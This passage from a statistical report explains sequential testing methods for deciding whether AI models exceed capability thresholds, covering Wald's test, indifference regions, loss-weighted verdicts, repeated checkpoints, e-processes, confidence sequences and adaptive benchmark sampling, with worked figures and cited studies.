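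Each of 38 language models answered the whole bank and also took a short adaptive test. The adaptive test began with a random item, then chose each later item to match the model's current estimated ability. It stopped when the standard error fell to about 0.3 (0.316 in the detailed methods), on a scale where the students' abilities had a standard deviation of about 1.

The short tests averaged 37 items and ranged from 23 to 73. They used 1.3% of the bank and cut the average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the whole bank.

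As in the running example, most of the reduction in items came from accepting a less precise score. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, accepting a standard error of 0.316 reduced the test from 2,815 items to an average of 89 when items were drawn at random. Choosing items adaptively reduced the average further, to 58.

The two sets of estimates agree more closely than the stopping rule would suggest, typically differing by 0.15, half the standard error at which the tests stopped. Zheng and colleagues also report that the short tests ranked all 38 models in the same order as the whole bank. But the top two models had whole-bank abilities of 2.25 and 2.24, and short tests with standard errors of 0.3 should reverse their order almost half the time. One model that got 62.5% right on its short test also received a lower ability estimate than another that got 43.5% right, although adaptive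 selection would normally give two such similar models items of similar difficulty. A repeat of the study would probably not reproduce the perfect ranking.

The strongest models needed the longest tests. The hardest item in the bank had a difficulty of 1.44, so models with abilities above 2 got most items right, and each answer gave little information about their exact ability. The top model needed 73 items, while a model with an ability of 0.10 needed 23.

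A pass/fail test with a threshold of 0 would have the opposite pattern. Wald's test, with δ = 0.3, 5% error targets and items typical of this bank (difficulties near 0 and discriminations near 1), would average about 12 items for the top model and 92 for the model at 0.10. Scoring the second model takes fewer items than the pass/fail decision partly because the score isn't very precise. Its standard error of 0.316 gives a 95% interval of ±0.62, about twice the distance from the threshold to either edge of the indifference region.

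Such a score often can't settle a pass/fail question. If a hospital set its threshold at an ability of 1.0, close to the average of the 38 models, 21 of the models would have whole-bank abilities within 0.62 of the threshold. For those models, the interval from a short test would usually contain the threshold, so the hospital would have to keep testing to reach a verdict.

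## How should the error rates and the indifference region be set?

Before a sequential test begins, the tester has to choose the error rates α and β and the two edges of the indifference region. The table shows four versions of Wald's test for a 50% threshold, each with the same target for both error rates.

| Edges | Target error rates | Required lead | Average items at 50% | Wrong verdicts at 45% or 55% | Wrong verdicts at 40% or 60% |
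|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 5% | 8 | 64 | 17% | 3.8% |
| 40% and 60% | 1% | 12 | 144 | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| 45% and 55% | 5% | 15 | 225 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 45% and 55% | 1% | 23 | 529 | 1.0% | under 0.01% |

For a model exactly at the threshold, halving the indifference region roughly quadruples the average number of items, while cutting the error rates from 5% to 1% roughly doubles it. The average length at 50% is the square of the required lead. Halving the region doubles that lead, while the stricter error rates move the boundaries from 2.94 to 4.60, a factor of 1.56, or about 2.4 when squared. For a model at an edge of the region, the stricter error rates add only about 60% to the average length, but halving the region still nearly quadruples it, from 37 items to 136.

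Adaptive testing can't avoid the fourfold increase. Even a fully adaptive test needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to tell whether a success rate lies a distance ε above or below one half, a fact used in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026).

The last two columns show that the indifference region and the error rates are linked, because the tester sets only the lead in these tests. A lead of fifteen gives error rates of 5% at true success rates of 45% and 55%, and 0.2% at 40% and 60%. An evaluator can therefore list several true success rates, decide how often a wrong verdict would be tolerable at each, and choose the smallest lead that meets every limit.

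### Unequal losses

Equal error rates make sense when both mistakes are about equally bad. If missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm, β should be smaller than α. If the tester in the running example sets β at 1% and leaves α at 5%, right answers still have to lead by eight for "exceeds", but wrong answers now have to lead by twelve for "does not exceed". The actual error rates are then 0.7% for false negatives and 3.9% for false positives.

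Weak models account for most of the extra items, because the tester now wants more evidence before clearing a model. The average length rises from 37 to 56 items for a model at 40%, but only from 37 to 39 for a model at 60%. A model at exactly 50% takes 96 items on average and gets the verdict "exceeds" 60% of the time.

How far apart α and β should be depends on the losses and on how common dangerous models are. Start with the verdict itself, once testing has ended. Let q be the probability, given the answers, that the model is above the threshold. A verdict of "exceeds" is wrong with probability 1 − q, and a verdict of "does not exceed" is wrong with probability q. Their expected losses are

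"exceeds": (1 − q) × loss from a false positive

"does not exceed": q × loss from a false negative

The first is smaller whenever

q > (loss from a false positive) / (loss from a false positive + loss from a false negative)

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the same formula for approving a production process. The tester can also state the rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, since the odds that the model is above the threshold equal the prior odds times that ratio. The verdict should be "exceeds" when

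likelihood ratio > (loss from a false positive / loss from a false negative) × (prior odds that the model is below the threshold)

*Removable Defects* (2026) deals with systems that must either act or escalate a task to someone else. It likewise describes the best rule as a likelihood-ratio test whose cutoff is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a true accuracy of 60% and an 80% chance of having one of 40%, and that a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The prior odds that the model is below the threshold are 4 to 1, so the cutoff for the likelihood ratio is 4/25, or 0.16. If the model gets 23 of 50 items right, its likelihood ratio is 1.5⁻⁴, or 0.198. This is above the cutoff, so the verdict should be "exceeds", even though the model got fewer than half the items right and the probability that its true accuracy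 is 60% is only 4.7%. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.047 × 25, or 1.18, for "does not exceed" and 0.95 for "exceeds". With 22 right answers, the probability falls to 2.1% and the verdict changes to "does not exceed".

If the threshold is a quality bar for release, as for the model that sorts medical letters, the losses are the other way round. With the same prior and false positives 25 times as bad, the cutoff becomes 100, and the model needs 31 right answers out of 50. These are the pass marks and the resulting error rates for a fixed test of 50 items:

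| Costlier mistake | Right answers needed | False positives at 40% | False negatives at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative, 25 times | 23 | 23% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 27 | 3.1% | 16% |
| False positive, 25 times | 31 | 0.1% | 55% |

In a test of fixed length, one error rate can fall only if the other rises. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) shows the same trade-off in manufacturing, where a heavier penalty for approving bad processes led to more good ones being rejected. In a sequential test, the tester can lower one error rate by using more items instead of raising the other.

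The same losses determine whether the extra items are worth running. With the 20% prior, each test has an expected loss of 0.8 × α + 0.2 × 25 × β, measured in false alarms. This is 0.22 for the rule of eight and 0.07 for the test with leads of eight and twelve. The second test uses about 16 more items on average, so it is worth using if a false alarm costs more than about 105 items, or $21,000 at $200 per item. That is little compared with the cost of needlessly restricting a commercial model.

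For a quality bar, the tester would swap the two leads, requiring a lead of twelve to conclude "exceeds" and eight to conclude "does not exceed". A model at exactly 50% would then pass 40% of the time.

### Thresholds near zero

Some capabilities are worrying even if the model succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. To rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs a run of failures so long that a model with a 1% success rate would produce it at most 5% of the time. The chance that such a model fails n times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Ruling out 10%, the threshold in Gekker and colleagues' example of self-spreading code, takes only 29 failures in a row, while ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

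By the rule of three, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. The absence of successes doesn't show that the rate is zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this point about medical risks in 1983, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying bounds back to 1934.

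Requiring the model to fail every item can also flag a safe model. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, ten times below the limit, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. The false positive rate is 5% or less only if the true rate is 0.017% or lower. The 299-item test therefore has an indifference region from 0.017% to 1%, even if the tester never specified one. A tester who plans from the start to allow one success needs 473 items.

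A sequential test identifies capable models quickly but saves few items on models that never succeed. In a Wald test that compares 0.1% with 1% at 5% error rates, each failure subtracts 0.009 from the log-likelihood ratio, so a verdict of "does not exceed" requires 326 failures in a row. A success adds 2.30, which takes another 254 failures to cancel. Two successes within the first 185 items are enough for "exceeds", so a model with a true rate of 10% gets its verdict after about 20 items.

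Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses a slightly different question: how strongly a clean result, with no harmful outputs, favors half a given rate of harmful outputs over the full rate. On 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as probable for a model with a 0.5% rate as for one with a 1% rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. At those rates, a single harmful output is stronger evidence, since it is 1.5 times as probable for the model with the higher rate. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result is less than twice as probable at the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur recommends that evaluators who face rates this low look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

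One alternative is a procedure that would often give a positive result for a dangerous model. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign, a systematic attempt to draw out the harmful behavior, that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. The success rate against safe models matters just as much, since a campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence. In a capability test, the evaluator could move the threshold away from zero by giving the model better tools or testing the steps of a task separately. The evaluator would then have to justify the link between the new threshold and the original danger.

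All of these figures assume independent trials. Running the same ten tasks 30 times each gives 300 results, but they provide little information about how the model would perform on an eleventh task.

### What the indifference region commits an evaluator to

A developer who chooses edges of 40% and 60% accepts in advance that the rule of eight will return "does not exceed" 17% of the time for a model at 55%. If that error rate is unacceptable, the upper edge is too high.

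The upper edge of the indifference region should be the lowest success rate at which a miss would be a serious failure, and the lower edge should be the highest success rate at which a false alarm would be a serious failure. If 50% is a hard safety limit, the upper edge should be 50% and the whole region should lie below it. A region from 40% to 50% is half as wide as the one in the running example, so the test would need more trials on average.

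The tester has to fix the edges of the indifference region before seeing any answers. Suppose the plan sets them at 45% and 55% with 5% error rates, so the test stops when either right or wrong answers lead by fifteen. Partway through, wrong answers lead by eight. The developer would like to release the model, so the tester widens the region to 40% and 60%, where a lead of eight is enough, and reports "does not exceed". If right answers had led by eight, the tester would have continued to fifteen. A tester who does this will wrongly report "does not exceed" for a model at 55% accuracy 19% of the time, about four times the planned rate. A model at exactly 50% will get the same result 65% of the time.

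Applying the change in both directions does not help either. The procedure then becomes the rule of eight, and anyone who reports it with the original edges is claiming 5% error rates at 45% and 55% when the actual rates are 17%.

Readers can detect such changes only if the developer publishes the plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For full credit, a report must give the scores that would indicate the presence or absence of a capability, justify them, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test. The standard also covers "falsification" conditions, which are results that would overturn the report's conclusions.

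Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions. All three predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available.

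### Region width and real accuracy

In his second simulation, Thompson varied δ, half the width of the indifference region, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran each test with error targets of 5% and 1%. Test length fell steeply at first as δ increased, then levelled off. Accuracy stayed about the same up to a δ of 0.3. In his setting, raising δ further saved few items and caused more errors.

His results for δ = 0.2 show how little the error targets can matter:

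| Stopping rule | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 62.6 items, 95.7% correct | 85.6 items, 95.7% correct |
| Generalized ratio | 53.6 items, 95.3% correct | 67.9 items, 96.0% correct |

With the SPRT, the stricter target added 23 items per test but made no visible difference to accuracy. This may be partly because the 200-item maximum cut some of the longest tests short.

Accuracy can also be higher than the nominal level. Thompson cites a 1999 study by Eggen in which about 95% of verdicts were correct at nominal levels of 90%, 85% and 80%. The nominal level applies to a test taker at the edge of the indifference region, while the share of correct verdicts is an average over all test takers. That average depends on how many of them are close to the threshold, as with the spread and bunched groups of models in the previous section.

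Thompson recommends that testers simulate the test with their own item bank and population, then use the δ that gives the shortest tests at the accuracy they need. He says they should never pick δ arbitrarily, and he also rejects setting the edges of the indifference region by estimating the weakest test taker who should pass and the strongest who should fail.

That advice fits a licensing exam better than a safety threshold. An exam board knows roughly how able its next thousand candidates will be, but a developer doesn't know where its next model will fall, and high average accuracy doesn't help much if the model being tested is at 58%. For a safety threshold, it seems better to set the region's edges by their consequences, then use simulation to estimate how long the test will be. If it would be too long, the developer can still widen the region before testing starts and report having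 done so.

### When "inconclusive" should be a permitted verdict

Wald's test always ends in one of two verdicts, even for a model whose true rate is inside the indifference region. *Error control for probabilistic model checking* presents a method that limits the probability of error at every true rate by sometimes returning "undecided".

In the running example, a tester can build such a procedure from two Wald tests on the same answers, one comparing 40% with 50% and the other comparing 50% with 60%. The verdict is "exceeds" if the second test accepts 60%, "does not exceed" if the first accepts 40%, and "inconclusive" if both accept 50%. With 5% error targets, a model at or below 50% gets "exceeds" at most about 5% of the time, and a model at or above 50% gets "does not exceed" at most about 5% of the time. A model at exactly 50% gets "inconclusive" about nine times in ten.

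The drawback is a longer test. By Wald's formula, a model at 60% needs about 130 items to get an "exceeds" verdict, compared with 37 under the rule of eight.

An option that needs fewer items is to keep the rule of eight and report "inconclusive" when the test reaches its maximum length. With a maximum of 51 items, this lowers the error rate at the edges of the indifference region from 7.9% to about 3%. But 22% of tests end without a verdict for a model with a true success rate of 40% or 60%, and 48% do for a model at 50%.

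Allowing the third verdict makes sense when it leads to a third action, such as running more items, commissioning an expert study or releasing the model to a small group first. McCaslin and colleagues include a one-sided version in their sample report. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the capability is absent, while a score of 60% or more is only some evidence that it is present and leads to further testing.

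If no third action exists, an "inconclusive" result only postpones the choice, and the people making it may treat the result as whichever verdict they prefer. The plan should therefore state what happens after an inconclusive result. For a dangerous capability, the sensible default is to apply the safeguards until further testing reaches a verdict. The developer should then count inconclusive results as "exceeds" when it calculates how many safe models the procedure will restrict.

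### Successive checkpoints and several thresholds

The error rates so far apply to one test of one model. A developer may test many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and each test adds another chance of error. Under the rule of eight, a checkpoint at 40% has a 3.75% chance of a false positive. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints, each on fresh items, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9625¹⁰, or 32%. With twenty checkpoints, it is 53%.

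The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For an overall α of 5% across ten checkpoints, each test gets an α of 0.5%. With β still at 5%, "exceeds" then requires a lead of thirteen, while "does not exceed" still requires eight. The chance of a false positive across all ten tests is at most 4.9%. The correction mainly lengthens the tests of capable checkpoints. It raises the average number of items from 37 to about 40 for a checkpoint at 40%, and from 37 to 61 for one at 60%. It also holds when the checkpoints' results are related, for instance because they answered the same items.

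The error rate to divide depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. If one "exceeds" triggers safeguards for the whole training run, repeated tests raise the number of false alarms but make a miss less likely. Repeated tests are more dangerous when the developer is looking for a checkpoint to release. Ten checkpoints that are all at 60% have a 32% chance of producing at least one "does not exceed", and the developer may then release that one. The tester should divide β in this case, and also when a developer reruns the test on a single model until it gets the verdict it wants.

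Testing for several thresholds causes the same problem. A model at 40% on each of five separate capabilities has a 17% chance of at least one false positive under the rule of eight. Dividing α by five fixes this. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a hundred thresholds would raise it to at most nineteen. But each capability still needs its own items. Wu and colleagues prove that the total number of items has to grow in proportion to the number of settings, unless the settings have something in common.

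A developer often doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be. In that case, it can give the k-th test an error allowance of α / (k × (k + 1)). For an overall 5%, that is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the series runs. Later tests take longer because their allowances are smaller, and the tenth requires a lead of nineteen for "exceeds".

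Medical regulators face a related problem when manufacturers keep updating their software. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated policies that approve an update if it appears at most slightly worse than an earlier version on some measures and better on at least one. Under simple policies that tested every update at a fixed error rate, bad approvals often added up to a gradual decline in accuracy, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Policies that limited errors across the whole series of updates controlled this decline and still approved most useful updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

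Small capability gains can add up in the same way. If a developer skips the test whenever a checkpoint seems no more than five points better than the one before, six updates can take a model from 30% to 60% without a test. The developer should always compare a new checkpoint with the fixed threshold, or with the last checkpoint that took the full test.

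## Do the error rates hold if one looks early or chooses items freely?

Wald's boundaries account for a check after every answer, whereas the 5% error rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single check after a number of items fixed in advance. Suppose a tester gives a model items in batches, checks after each batch whether its score differs from 50% at the 5% level, and stops as soon as it does. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 50% then has another chance of a misleading score at every check.

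According to *Sequential Analysis*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that the false-alarm rate rises from 5% with one look at the data to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks, 37.4% with 100 and 53.0% with 1,000. Lecture notes by Zhang give a rate of 19.3% for ten looks. Half of the false alarms are in each direction, so with ten looks a model at exactly 50% is labelled "exceeds" nearly 10% of the time instead of 2.5%.

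Ten separate tests on fresh items would do even worse, with a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeated looks at one growing set of answers are less harmful because each look includes all the earlier answers. But the error rate still approaches 100% as the looks continue. After n items, the numbers of correct and incorrect answers from a model at 50% typically differ by about √n, and the ordinary test requires a difference of about 1.96 × √n. If the test goes on long enough, a random swing is certain to exceed that.

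### Looks planned in advance

The simplest remedy is to plan the looks and make each one stricter. This approach, called a group-sequential design, is common in medical trials. The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial, for example, planned five analyses. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's calculation that ten looks, each at a significance level of 1.07%, have an overall error rate of 5%.

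The Pocock design uses the same significance level at every look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* mentions two objections to it, that trials stop early rather easily and that clinicians find it hard to accept a final result as non-significant when it would have passed an ordinary 5% test. The O'Brien–Fleming design avoids both problems by using a very strict level at first and one close to the ordinary level at the end. The Haybittle–Peto design is equally strict at every look except the last.

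The table shows how many correct answers a model needs under each design for a verdict of "exceeds", with a threshold of 50% and looks after 50, 100 and 150 items. The counts use the normal approximation and the boundaries given in *Sequential Analysis*. Each of the three designs has an overall error rate of 5%, with 2.5% on each side.

| Design | After 50 items | After 100 items | After 150 items |
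|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5% test at every look | 32 | 60 | 88 |
| Pocock | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 36 | 65 | 88 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 38 | 63 | 88 |

The ordinary test has a false-alarm rate of 10.7% over the three looks. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires 26 more right answers than wrong ones at every look, a fixed lead like the one in Wald's rule. At the last look it requires no more right answers than a single test of 150 items, so the two earlier looks have almost no downside.

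These designs fix the number and timing of the looks. In 1983, Lan and DeMets introduced a more flexible method, alpha spending, in which the tester decides beforehand how much of the 5% to use up by each stage of the test. If a look comes late, the tester recalculates the boundaries. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, the first look in a study of 198 people was planned after 66 but took place after 76. The significance level for that look rose from 2.26% to 2.53%, and the level for the second fell from 2.17% to 2.04%.

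Alpha spending guarantees the error rate only if the decision to look does not depend on the answers. A tester who schedules an extra look because the score is promising loses that guarantee.

### E-processes and Ville's bound

With an e-process, the tester can look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, here that the model's success rate is at or below some level q. It starts at 1, never falls below zero and depends only on the answers so far. By definition, if the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process when the test stops is at most 1, whatever stopping rule the tester uses.

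The test is like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so no rule for when to stop can produce an expected profit. Turning one coin into twenty is therefore strong evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Ville's bound makes this exact. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof takes three steps:

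1. Let the tester stop as soon as the e-process reaches 1/α, or after n items if it has not. Its expected value at that point is at most 1.
2. In the tests that reached 1/α, the value is at least 1/α, and in the others it is at least zero. The expected value is therefore at least 1/α times the chance of having reached 1/α within n items.
3. That product is at most 1, so the chance is at most α. This holds for every n, and therefore also for a test that goes on forever.

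For right-or-wrong items, the likelihood ratio of a higher rate p1 against q is an e-process. Each right answer multiplies it by p1/q and each wrong answer by (1 − p1)/(1 − q). For a model with a true rate of p, the expected multiplier is

p × p1/q + (1 − p) × (1 − p1)/(1 − q)

When p equals q, the expected multiplier is p1 + (1 − p1) = 1. It is smaller when p is lower, because right answers have the larger multiplier and become rarer. So the ratio is not expected to grow for any model at or below q. For example, if q is 50% and p1 is 60%, a right answer multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.8. The expected multiplier is then 1 for a model at 50% and 0.98 for a model at 45%.

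With α at 5%, Ville's bound gives a boundary of 20, compared with 19 in Wald's test. The difference comes from how each treats the tests that don't reach that boundary. For a model at p0, the expected likelihood ratio at the end of Wald's test is 1. Ignoring overshoot, the 5% of tests that end at 19 contribute 0.95 to this expected value, and the 95% that end at 1/19 contribute 0.05. Ville's bound allows for all the other tests ending at zero, in which case 5% of tests could reach 20.

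In the running example, both boundaries require a lead of eight. If the tester removes the lower boundary and tests indefinitely, the chance that a model at 40% ever leads by eight is (2/3)⁸, or 3.9%, compared with 3.75% in Wald's test.

### What the tester gains and loses

With an e-process, the tester doesn't have to commit to a stopping rule. The test can end because the money ran out, and an outside evaluator can continue it later with fresh items, starting from the e-process's last value. The guarantee also covers a composite hypothesis, one that includes many possible rates, because the same calculation applies to every rate at or below q.

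The tester may also change p1 during the test, for example by raising it after a run of right answers. The new value applies only to later items, so their expected multipliers are still at most 1. By contrast, the generalized likelihood ratio test uses the rate that best fits the answers already given, so Wald's boundaries don't guarantee its error rates. The tester still can't change q or α after seeing answers.

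The answers don't have to be independent, because the proof requires only that the chance of a right answer to the next item, given everything so far, is at most q. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) relies on this to certify groups of AI agents whose failures are related.

The price is that nothing limits the false negative rate, β. It depends on how long the tester is willing to continue. Suppose the tester wants evidence that a model is above 50% and uses the ratio of 60% to 50%. A model at 60% reaches the boundary of 20 after about 150 items on average, compared with about 130 for a Wald test of the same two rates with 5% error rates. These are approximate false negative rates for a model at 60% if the tester gives up at a maximum length:

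| Maximum length | Chance of missing a model at 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 items | 60% |
| 200 items | 25% |
| 400 items | 5% |

A fixed-length test with both error rates at 5% needs 268 items for the same question. The e-process therefore uses fewer items on average, but a tester who wants the same β has to allow for a longer test.

A model at or below 50% usually gets no verdict, because the e-process only measures evidence that the model exceeds the threshold. Failure to reach 20 is not evidence that the model is below the threshold. To show that, the tester needs a second e-process against the hypothesis that the rate is at or above 50%, such as the likelihood ratio of 40% to 50%.

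### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence extends this to every possible success rate. The tester runs one e-process for each rate and, after every item, keeps the rates whose e-process is still below 1/α. These rates form an interval. The true rate drops out only if its e-process reaches 1/α. When α is 5%, Ville's bound therefore implies that the true rate stays in every interval with at least 95% probability. The coverage guarantee of an ordinary 95% interval holds for only one check.

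To build such a sequence without choosing p1, the tester can average the likelihood ratios for all values of p1 between 0 and 1. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, and for right-or-wrong items it reduces to a short rule. After r right answers to n items, a rate p stays in the interval as long as

chance of exactly r right answers out of n at rate p > α / (n + 1)

As in Kingsbury and Weiss's method, the verdict is "above" or "below" once the whole interval is on that side of the threshold, and "undecided" until then. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses the same three outcomes to decide whether a language model's answers to a prompt are invalid more often than a set rate.

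With a threshold of 50% and α at 5%, eight right answers in a row are enough for a verdict of "exceeds". A model needs 36 right after 50 items, 66 after 100 and 95 after 150. The O'Brien–Fleming design requires 38, 63 and 88 at the same points, so allowing unlimited looks makes the test slightly more lenient at 50 items but stricter at 100 and 150.

The difference is larger when a score is close to the threshold. If a model scores a steady 60%, an ordinary 95% interval excludes 50% after just under 100 items, and this confidence sequence excludes it after about 280. The e-process that compares 60% with 50% would take about 150, because its alternative matches the model's score. A confidence sequence is therefore most useful when the tester has little idea how capable the model is.

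The rule has no indifference region, so a model at exactly 50% has at least a 95% chance of never getting a verdict. The tester has to set a maximum length and report "inconclusive" if the test reaches it. Unlike Kingsbury and Weiss's intervals, the sequence keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5% for any true rate, however often the tester checks.

### Drawing from a fixed benchmark

The calculations so far treat the items as draws from an unlimited population. If a tester instead wants to know whether a model gets more than half of a particular 500-question benchmark right, and never repeats a question, each answer also leaves fewer questions whose results are unknown.

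Suppose the model has answered 150 of the first 250 questions correctly on a 500-question benchmark. If its score on the whole benchmark were exactly half, it would get only 100 of the remaining 250 right, so its chance of getting the next question right would be 40%. When the test compares a success rate of 60% with this hypothesis, a right answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 60/40, or 1.5. The evidence grows faster as the benchmark runs out, since with an unlimited supply of questions the rate under the hypothesis would stay at 50% and a right answer would multiply the ratio by only 1.2.

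The rule for the confidence sequence stays the same, except that the tester uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to calculate the chance of r right answers. A model that scores a steady 60% then receives the verdict "exceeds" after about 180 of the 500 questions instead of 280.

This verdict applies only to those 500 questions. *CELEUS* (2026), which describes a method for testing language models on a fixed pool of questions, extends the result to the population by widening the interval on each side by

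√(log(2/α₂) / (2N))

Here N is the size of the pool and α₂ is the part of the error allowance set aside for this step. The formula assumes that the pool is a random sample from the population. With α₂ at 2.5%, the extra margin is 0.4 percentage points for a pool of 115,700 questions and 6.6 points for a pool of 500. Answering more questions from the same pool doesn't reduce this margin, so even after answering all 500, a model would need to score above 56.6% before one could conclude that its population rate exceeds half.

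### Choosing items by past answers

An e-process remains valid if the tester chooses each item based on earlier answers, but the hypothesis it tests becomes that the model's chance of success on each *chosen* item is at most q. The earlier model gets 75% of easy items and 5% of hard ones right, so it scores 40% on the half-easy, half-hard bank. If the tester increasingly chooses easy items, the e-process will probably reach 20, but this shows only that the model succeeds more than half the time on some of the items.

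If the items have accurate IRT curves, the adaptive tests described earlier avoid this problem, because the likelihood ratio takes each item's difficulty into account. When the curves may be wrong, the tester can instead choose items at random with unequal, known probabilities and weight the answers to compensate. If the tester draws hard items 80% of the time and easy ones 20% of the time, a right answer to a hard item counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and one to an easy item as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The expected value per item is

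0.8 × 0.05 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 2.5 = 0.40

This is the model's score on the bank. The method requires every item to have some chance of selection, since weighting cannot correct for items the tester never draws.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combine this weighting with predictions. They use earlier models' results on the same benchmark to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly. After drawing a question, they estimate the score on the whole benchmark of N questions as

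average prediction + (answer − prediction) / (N × probability of drawing that question)

An answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Bad predictions make the estimate more variable, but the correction keeps its average at the true score. The confidence sequence therefore shrinks more slowly but remains valid.

A question with a tenth of the usual probability of being chosen gets ten times the usual correction. To keep the e-process from going below zero, the tester must then place smaller bets on every question, which slows the test. Hsu and Shekhar also tried an e-process built from likelihood ratios, which is less sensitive to rare questions but more sensitive to bad predictions.

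Hsu and Shekhar tested both on simulated benchmarks of 500 questions and counted the questions needed to narrow the interval to widths from 5 to 15 percentage points. In the main comparison, they simulated five kinds of new model, using predictions based on real results from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. No way of choosing questions was best in every case. Drawing questions with equal probability was often competitive with the adaptive rules and sometimes better. They plot the stopping times but do not give an overall percentage saving.

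The intervals shrank more slowly when the new model was unlike the earlier ones. In one case, the simulated model averaged 94% and the earlier models 26%. A developer testing a much stronger new model could face the same slowdown. The evidence is also preliminary, because the main comparison used 16 runs per setting. To save computation, Hsu and Shekhar checked only a grid of candidate scores, and they warn that this version is not in general a valid confidence sequence.

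### Savings in CELEUS

CELEUS gets its predictions from a smaller language model instead of past results. It favours questions whose predictions seem most likely to be wrong, but gives every remaining question at least 40% of the probability it would have under equal sampling. This caps each correction at 2.5 times its usual size. CELEUS never repeats a question, and it combines the answers so far with predictions for the rest of the pool.

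In the main experiment, each test stopped when the interval for the model's population error rate was 5 percentage points wide. The experiment covered three pools of questions and six pairs of a smaller and a larger model, with 50 runs each. The table shows the median number of questions each method needed.

| Pool | Standard e-process, equal sampling | CELEUS without predictions, equal sampling | Full CELEUS |
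|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 68,221 items on sentiment | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU, 115,700 items on academic subjects | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News, 127,600 items on news topics | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer questions than the standard e-process. It achieved most of that saving without the predictions or the adaptive choice of questions, and adding both reduced the number of questions by a further 18% to 37%.

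Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups the questions based on the answers so far and then uses the same answers to calculate its intervals. In a separate simulation, its nominal 95% intervals missed the true rate 16.1% of the time when the test stopped, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods.

These error rates are well below 5%, so the intervals are wider than necessary. A tester who fixed the number of questions in advance and used an ordinary 95% interval would need at most 1,537 random questions for the same width. CELEUS used two to four times as many, but it lets the tester watch the interval and stop at any point. That is more useful for a pass/fail decision than for estimating a score to a set precision, and the experiments tested only score estimation.

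The questions counted here are those for which CELEUS obtained a reference answer or a judgment to score against. Its sampling rule first runs the model under test on every question in the pool. The method is therefore worthwhile when human graders are the main expense, but it saves nothing on running the model, which is often the main expense for long agent tasks.

### Searching for a weak subgroup

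Some testers choose items freely because they are looking for trouble. They try a few cases, notice a weakness and pursue it, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such a search can prove. It can't measure average performance, since the auditor picks the hardest cases on purpose. They therefore replace the question about the average with two opposed hypotheses about subgroups of the inputs:

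- The model's hypothesis is that every subgroup above a minimum size, such as 5% of all inputs, has an average score of at least q.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that, from some point within the first m observations onward, every subgroup the auditor chooses has an average score below q.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the audit has found a weak subgroup. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means the system has passed this audit. If neither is rejected, the audit is inconclusive.

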